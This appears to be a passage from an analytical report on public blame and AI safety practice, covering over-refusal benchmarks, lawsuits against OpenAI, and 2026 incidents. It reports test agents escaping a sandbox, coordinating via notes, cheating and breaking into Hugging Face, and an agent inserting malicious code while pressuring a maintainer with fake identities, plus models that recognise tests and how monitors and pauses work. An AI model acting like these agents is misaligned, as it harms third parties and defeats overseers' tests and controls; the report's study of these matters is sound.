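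Control over a product also did not ensure that its developer fixed it well. xAI had at least as much control over Grok as Google had over Gemini, and competitors' models refused the same requests, but xAI chose measures that kept most of the feature. Willingness to lose users or revenue probably explains more of the difference between the two companies' responses than technical ability does.

### Publicity, lawsuits or the company's own data

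Google acted within days of bad publicity. The role of publicity in OpenAI's flattery case is less clear, since the company says it spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Meanwhile, people were complaining publicly. OpenAI's own data had helped cause the mistake, because the users in its trial liked the flattering model.

The parental controls followed legal and political pressure. On 25 August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 11 other companies about chatbots that harm children, according to Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI the next day. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had leverage because OpenAI wanted their approval to restructure its business, as Value the Markets' *Attorneys general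 warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* explains. By late September, California's attorney general said he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI was doing, Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported. The lawsuit alone may therefore have mattered less than it appears to.

OpenAI presumably had some of the relevant data before anyone sued. By spring 2025 it was studying emotional reliance on its models, but it had not made this part of its pre-release checks. xAI could have seen a surge of requests to undress people in images in its own records, yet it restricted Grok only after an international outcry.

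Companies appear to respond fastest when a fix takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as restoring last week's model. They take longer when the fix loses them users. Character.AI, for example, stopped offering chat to teenagers only after a year of lawsuits. Four scandals can't establish a rule, though. They also make companies look slow to act on their own data, because a fault that a developer notices in its records and quietly corrects never becomes a public scandal.

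### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the easiest form of cosmetic caution to measure. Researchers give a model harmless requests that look dangerous, along with similar-looking requests that are dangerous, and count how many of each it refuses. For example, a model should explain how to kill a computer process but not how to kill a colleague. If it refuses both, it may be reacting to the word "kill".

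Paul Röttger and colleagues built one of the first such benchmarks, XSTest, from 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. It refused far fewer when the researchers removed the safety instructions Meta supplied with it, so those few sentences had caused much of the problem.

XSTest is small and easy for later models, so Justin Cui and colleagues created OR-Bench (2025), with 80,000 prompts. They had one language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and used other models to remove any that were still harmful. They tested 32 models on the hardest of these prompts and on a set of harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was about 0.9, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same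 order on both sets.

Much over-refusal is therefore a side effect of a real attempt to stop dangerous answers. A clearer sign of cosmetic caution would be a model that starts refusing harmless requests more often without refusing harmful ones more often.

By 2025, developers were reporting very low refusal rates on easier tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic reported that the model refused 0.07% of harmless requests, compared with 0.45% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic chose those requests itself, and ordinary harmless requests are a much easier test than harmless requests that are made to look harmful in order to cause refusals. Even so, the low rates are evidence against the idea that years of bad publicity had made every chatbot too cautious to be useful.

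Training can also weaken the link between the two kinds of refusal. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began rewarding models for giving the most helpful answer that was still safe, instead of making them choose between full compliance and refusal. A question about how fireworks ignite might get an explanation of the chemistry without a recipe. OpenAI found that this made answers to ambiguous questions safer and more helpful than those of an earlier model.

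Some over-refusal is nevertheless a sensible price to pay when the danger is severe. Suppose that a stricter filter catches an extra share *a* of harmful requests and wrongly blocks an extra share *b* of harmless ones. If *r* is the share of all requests that are harmful, the filter is worth having when

*a* × *r* × *D* > *b* × (1 − *r*) × *c*

Here *D* is the average harm from answering a harmful request, and *c* is the average harm from refusing a harmless one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter catches an extra 5% of harmful requests but blocks an extra 1% of harmless ones, then out of a million requests it stops 50 more harmful answers and refuses 9,990 more harmless requests. It is worthwhile only if *D* is at least about 200 times *c*.

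Help with a biological weapon easily passes that test, while an off-colour joke does not. *D* measures the extra harm the answer causes, so it is close to zero when the user could find the same information in a school textbook. *D* can also be low when the user can get around the refusal by rewording the question. A developer that worries about headlines will calculate differently, because a screenshot of a rude joke may embarrass it as much as a dangerous answer that nobody publishes.

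Anthropic's work on filters against chemical and biological weapons shows that effective safeguards can add few refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that the filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although running the model took about 24% more computing power.

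A chatbot that answers every mention of despair with a telephone number and ends the conversation may protect the developer while leaving a person alone. Refusal rates do not measure this harm, which matters in the suicide cases. A benchmark of harmless requests would not necessarily count the response as over-refusal, because the request involves real danger. A careful developer might accept an answer that looks bad in a screenshot, and would face the same problem as the honest mechanic in "Bad Reputation".

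### Safety claims as consumer deception

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts, mainly under consumer protection law. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitations of human emotion to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations.

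The states allege that several of OpenAI's safety measures were part of a façade, including its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age rating of its app. Florida took a similar approach in June, when it became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint opens with a picture of one of the company's posts about safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

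Consumer protection law can penalise decoupling, the gap between a company's words and its actions, but a company can close that gap either by making its product safer or by saying less. Florida is asking the court, among other things, to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI could largely satisfy that demand by editing its website.

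The eight states seek penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that a similar campaign against Meta led in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, presumably because it did not want to bear the cost alone.

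OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lacked, that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted policies for the entire industry. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, mostly to learn or get things done. That may be accurate, but an average gives little information about the few teenagers who talk to it for hours, and the lawsuits are largely about them. OpenAI's request for common rules is reasonable, since a single company that restricts teenagers may lose them to a less careful one, though the request would also draw attention away from what OpenAI did.

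State attorneys general wrote to AI companies in August 2025 and asked them again for better safeguards that December, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Politics may have influenced whom they sued. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued are Republicans. When Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October, Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate, according to Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). A lawsuit can be justified whatever its motive, but developers will learn less from blame if they think it depends on who their enemies are.

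### Research on harm in everyday use

Most of these scandals involved people using a finished product in ordinary ways. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that researchers rarely publish on such harms. They identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, such as persuasion, medical and financial settings, or false information.

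Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial and reputational reasons to avoid studying harms that their own products cause. A paper showing that a chatbot makes some users dependent could help lawyers who are suing its maker. But universities have no products to protect, and they published almost as little about these harms. They probably lack data, because only the companies can see how millions of people use their chatbots.

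The figures depend on how Strauss and colleagues sorted the papers. They used an AI model to identify safety research and searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find the high-stakes topics, so they will have missed papers that used other words. They left out the system cards in which developers report safety tests, and they could not count unpublished work. Their data end a month before ChatGPT's flattering update, so they can't show whether the scandals of 2025 and 2026 led to more research, though OpenAI's report on users in crisis is one sign that they did.

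More research would not necessarily have prevented that update, since OpenAI released it without drawing on its own work on emotional reliance.

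## The agent incidents of 2026 and what changed inside the companies

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing escaped their isolated environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident caused a scandal, and no deployer or user shared the blame because OpenAI had built the models, set the task and run the test. The failure also happened in work that outsiders normally never see, so it is a good case for studying whether blame improves such work.

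### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves using software tools. They had to find and exploit weaknesses in practice programs, inside an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of these may have been impossible.

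Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found a way onto the internet, left notes for one another, and broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers. They took control of some of its servers and copied a limited amount of private data, but this did not improve their scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed, also by cheating, and wrongly believed that the test would check how they had found it.

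OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and the agents' notes, according to OpenAI's technical report. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the next day OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

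Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its part in the break-in on 20 July, after agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and set off an alert there. It then told Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July.

### Why the safeguards were off

OpenAI's public products give models standing instructions to stay within bounds, use filters to block dangerous requests, and can have a second model review risky actions. OpenAI used none of these safeguards in the test. It later found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software from its public products could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before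 the break-in. This monitoring covers a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) as well as its actions.

Both figures probably make the safeguards look better than they would have been in July. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring since then, and investigators who know what happened find it easier to decide what a monitor should look for. A 100-fold reduction is also less reassuring when many agents are at work. If each of *N* agents independently has a chance *p* of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is

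1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In an invented example, if 1,000 agents each had a 1% chance of breaking out, at least one breakout would be almost certain. Cutting each agent's chance to 0.01% would lower the risk to about 10%, but with 10,000 agents it would be 63%. One breakout may be enough, because the agents at OpenAI told one another what they had found.

The missing safeguards appear at first to fit the prediction that visible safety work crowds out hidden work. OpenAI protected the models that customers and journalists could try, but left the same protections off models that nobody outside the company was looking at. The law may have a similar gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, which the company never meant to release.

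OpenAI says it left safeguards off so that the test would show the models' full ability. Filters that stop a model from hacking also prevent testers from learning how well it can hack, and a company that underestimates that ability may release the model with too little protection. Anthropic says it is standard to run such tests without cyber safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, also turned off misuse filters in a test that July. Commercial reputation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the practice.

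OpenAI turned off the filters because it wanted to measure the agent's full ability. That doesn't explain why nobody was watching, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't change the agent's score.

OpenAI already had such monitors. Before the incident, they covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. The public could see neither, so this monitoring counts against the idea that OpenAI neglected whatever was out of sight. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which, if true, means it underestimated the risk of the tests.

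Crowding out, as the multitask model describes it, can be the cause only if work on the public products also took resources away from protecting internal tests. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that it did. If anything, that work made internal protection easier, because OpenAI had already written the instructions and built the review system that would have helped.

Better monitoring might not have been enough either, because OpenAI had at least as much trouble passing on warnings and acting on them as noticing them. Staff saw the warning signs in May and June and let the test run. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the agents' notes or understand their significance, though responders had found them about a week earlier.

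### Pauses, monitors and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

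OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. The most severe alerts now page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The 30-minute rule fits the failure well, because it would have required the staff on call in June to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. Its weakness is that people still had to make the decision, and agents working at machine speed can do a lot in half an hour. By November, OpenAI had automated part of the process. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the system pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes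 a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it.

The table shows what had resumed and what had lasted by early December 2026.

| | In August or early September | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks | Resumed again after a second pause, 20 September to 1 October |
| The largest planned run | On hold until 28 August | Restarted |
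| Some smaller experimental runs | On hold | Unclear |
| Monitoring | Compulsory for tool use in training and tests | Extended to everything frontier research models do |
| Severe alerts | Staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | Automatic pause if a research model reaches the internet |

The second pause is the best evidence that the monitoring was real. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. Monitoring designed only for show would probably not have exposed another embarrassing failure two months after the first. But OpenAI's isolated environments had failed again, despite the improvements made over the summer.

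OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources away from training, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Committing resources doesn't by itself prove that safety work is real, since clothing brands spent heavily on audits that found little, but OpenAI's monitors did find something.

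The pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after publishing its report on the incident, and released GPT-6 Astra six days after the restart, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paused run was for later versions of Astra, so OpenAI did not rush that run into a product. OpenAI also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

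Some of the new approach is still only an intention. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, says developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently, but almost everything the public knows about the later changes comes from OpenAI.

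### How much of this was due to blame?

OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the incident and to Astra, which it decided on 7 August might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the framework already called for a pause at that level.

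Some of the measures have a clear cause. OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use because of what it had learned about Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says that when OpenAI first spoke of pausing some work, it gave Astra's abilities as the reason.

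The incident would have worried OpenAI even without publicity, because agents had taken administrator control of one of its own research clusters. Its staff may also have pushed for changes. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers were concerned because the problem was more widespread than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

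OpenAI's behaviour before and after the publicity gives a rough idea of what blame added. In early July it knew that an intruder had taken over an internal service, and it restarted the tests within two days. After 21 July it paused some of its most important training for two weeks. But by then the agents had broken into another company, which is far more serious than an outage. OpenAI also blocked the test the day before the public learned of its role, so it did not need public blame to make that first decision. Blame might have made the later pause longer or broader, but there is no way to tell by how much.

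The effect on disclosure is easier to see. On 23 July, Brockman avoided journalists' questions about the incident. By the next day, other AI executives were demanding details and OpenAI had promised a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. OpenAI published the 38-page report on 26 August. It includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the advice in June to let the test continue.

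OpenAI may have been less forthcoming about incidents that attracted less attention. The Australian government said that OpenAI did not tell it about a breach of its national health-care system until 84 days after the breach happened. OpenAI may not have known for much of that time, since in late September it was still reviewing records of its agents' activity going back to January. In November, California sued OpenAI over agents that allegedly escaped more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The state claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of these incidents (Focal News, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes*). If the state is right, blame led OpenAI to account thoroughly for the most publicized incident but not to disclose many of the others.

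After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had also breached real systems during tests. It found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. This resembles Johnson's finding that publicity about one dangerous workplace improved others, though we can't tell from the timing alone whether OpenAI's scandal caused Anthropic to investigate.

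### Claude Mythos 5 and the problem with better test results

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had its own incident in late July. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and misuse filters off (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

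In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The AI Security Institute says no harm resulted. Neither company sold its model to the public in the form the institute tested.

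The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Journalists and developers who ask a chatbot whether hacking strangers is wrong will therefore learn little about what it does as an agent.

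Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is strong language for a company to use about its own product, though UK AISI had already made the facts public.

In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have made its models safer, or the models may have become better at recognising tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, it will attack in 40% of all runs. A newer model that suspects a test in 80% of runs will attack in only 10%, even though it is just as likely to attack when it doesn't suspect a test.

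Researchers could limit the comparison to runs in which the model doesn't mention suspecting a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down. Suspicion could also make a model less cautious, because a model that thinks nothing is real has less reason to hold back. In all four of Anthropic's own incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI's figures for Astra have the same problem. The company built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI knew which failure it wanted to prevent, and a future incident may look different.

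A score of zero also leaves room for rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean tests it could be about 3%, which would matter a great deal with thousands of agents at work. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and referred to signs that the model could recognise tests. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports more such signs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

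### Calls for a slower pace

In June, before the incident, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow down. More calls came after the incident, including an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay by Dario Amodei. OpenAI used the word "pacing" when it announced its own slowdown in August, and Fortune connects the word with a public letter signed after the hack.

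*Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, welcomes a letter of this kind as a major landmark and gives most of the credit to Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. It also mentions what it calls a conspiracy theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter. Such suspicion is hard to avoid when the companies that would have to slow down say they favour doing so.

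OpenAI has paused some of its training twice without waiting for anyone else, for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the autumn. These pauses bear on Anthropic's argument that a developer which pauses alone lets its least careful rivals set the pace. OpenAI still has one of the strongest public models, but a company with a lead can easily absorb a pause of a few weeks, and nobody has tried stopping for a year.

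On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text:

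perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

*n* is the number of words or parts of words in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*th one before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5, so a lower number means better prediction.

One advantage of perplexity is that an outsider with access to a model's probabilities could calculate it. Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

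The objection about reinforcement learning is especially serious after the Hugging Face incident. This kind of training can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the perplexity limit while its models became more capable. OpenAI's own investigation found that, during one of the reinforcement learning runs behind the model mainly responsible for the break-in, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have touched, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. A perplexity limit could lead developers to do more of that kind of training.

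## Outside evaluators and legal penalties

Almost everything the public knows about OpenAI's new monitoring comes from OpenAI. An outside evaluator could check it, but factory audits show that an outside check may achieve very little. In Gujarat, polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors, who filed false readings until researchers changed how the auditors were hired and paid. AI developers also mostly choose their own evaluators.

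The most common evaluator in these arrangements is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR is funded by donations, cannot take them from employees of frontier developers, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its *Updates* page lists commitments of about $71 million, raised in the six months to August 2026. An offended developer therefore can't cut METR's income the way a plant in Gujarat could cut its auditor's. But it can cut METR's access to models, documents and staff, and METR also relies on developers for extensive free use of their models.

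### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, read their raw reasoning and see non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which no company had a right to approve. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

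However, a company could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. If, for example, eight companies joined and the four that turned out to have serious problems left, the public report would accurately describe four well-run companies but give a misleading picture of the industry. In the actual evaluation, the four companies that stayed accepted METR's uncomfortable conclusion that their agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, though not very robust ones.

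METR openly acknowledges how much it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. This was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it affected how hard METR pushed back on redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as most careful researchers would. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which seems a more serious concession. Chemical companies had little to gain from being careful after Bhopal because the public couldn't tell them apart, and an evaluator that has seen inside four AI developers is unusually well placed to compare them.

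### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spoke with nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. OpenAI paid them nothing but let them use about $400,000 worth of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not be sure that its analysis was honest.

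OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned repairs. The questions therefore did not cover the staff's advice on 27 June to continue the test despite an alert, even though it was given during the period under investigation.

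LeBaron and colleagues found that brands control factory audits in much the same way, by deciding when and where the auditor looks. But although OpenAI had planned for only two days, it invited the investigators back twice and gave them far more transcripts after they found gaps in the data. They then substantially revised their findings. A company that only wanted a favorable report would have had little reason to give them more access.

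OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions, and they reported no important redactions beyond those they had noted. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft, and readers can't judge how much difference that made.

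### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and asks METR to criticise them. METR sees an unredacted version and can ask for more evidence, but it starts from Anthropic's argument rather than building its own. It also comments on Anthropic's redactions. In its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR examined all five redactions and concluded that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

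METR's next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, and had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about the risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

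METR published two versions of this review. One assessed the report as Anthropic first wrote it, and the other anticipated the changes that METR said it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR recommended that people read the first version of the review. Otherwise they might have seen only a corrected report and an approving review, and never learned about the mistake.

METR's first review, in 2025, provides firmer evidence that a review changed a report. According to METR, the process led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's own review. Much of the benefit of a good review may come from changes to drafts that the public never sees, which makes it hard to credit the evaluator.

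METR's access also revealed that Anthropic's public report in August 2026 differed from its private version. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

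The public statement wasn't false, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. But a company has an obvious reason to prefer wording that keeps it below a threshold, and only someone who had read both versions could point out the change.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team access like that of its employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received desks and company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined beforehand and decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

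METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, shows how much such redactions can remove. METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks since August and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

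That is a respectable reason, since even a critic of Anthropic might not want its rivals to learn how to go faster. But the redactions also removed what other scientists would need to check METR's judgement. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that such evidence should be published. She says companies would find it much harder to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators if everyone could see the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions.

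Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks they oversee. The critic SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

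The point about authority seems the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Social ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. The nuclear industry's inspectors seem to have been demanding even though they were colleagues and competitors of the people they inspected, but a regulator backed them.

### How these arrangements compare with supplier audits

| | Who chose the evaluator? | Who paid? | What did it see? | Who could redact? | Could it publish freely? |
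|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR ran it, and companies volunteered | METR's donors; free use of models | Internal models, their reasoning, and non-public information | Each company | Yes, apart from redactions, but a company could leave unannounced |
| Inquiry at OpenAI | OpenAI | No payment from OpenAI; free use of a model | Transcripts and messages from set dates, and nine researchers | OpenAI | Yes, apart from redactions |
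| Reviews of risk reports | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | METR's donors | Unredacted reports and some further evidence | Anthropic | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Close access at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no money from AI companies | Much of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic, in set categories | Yes, apart from redactions |

These evaluators avoid one of the worst faults of the old audits in Gujarat, because their income doesn't depend on the company they examine. That may change if evaluation becomes a business. Anthropic is already working with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and most consultants need paying clients. The other protections in the Gujarat reform are missing. Nobody assigns evaluators to developers at random or routinely repeats part of their work to check it.

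METR does find faults, unlike many factory auditors. In March 2026 it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. In October it published similar results from OpenAI, where one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had tested the monitoring. Such monitoring is a good example of hidden safety work, and in both cases outsiders had tried to break it.

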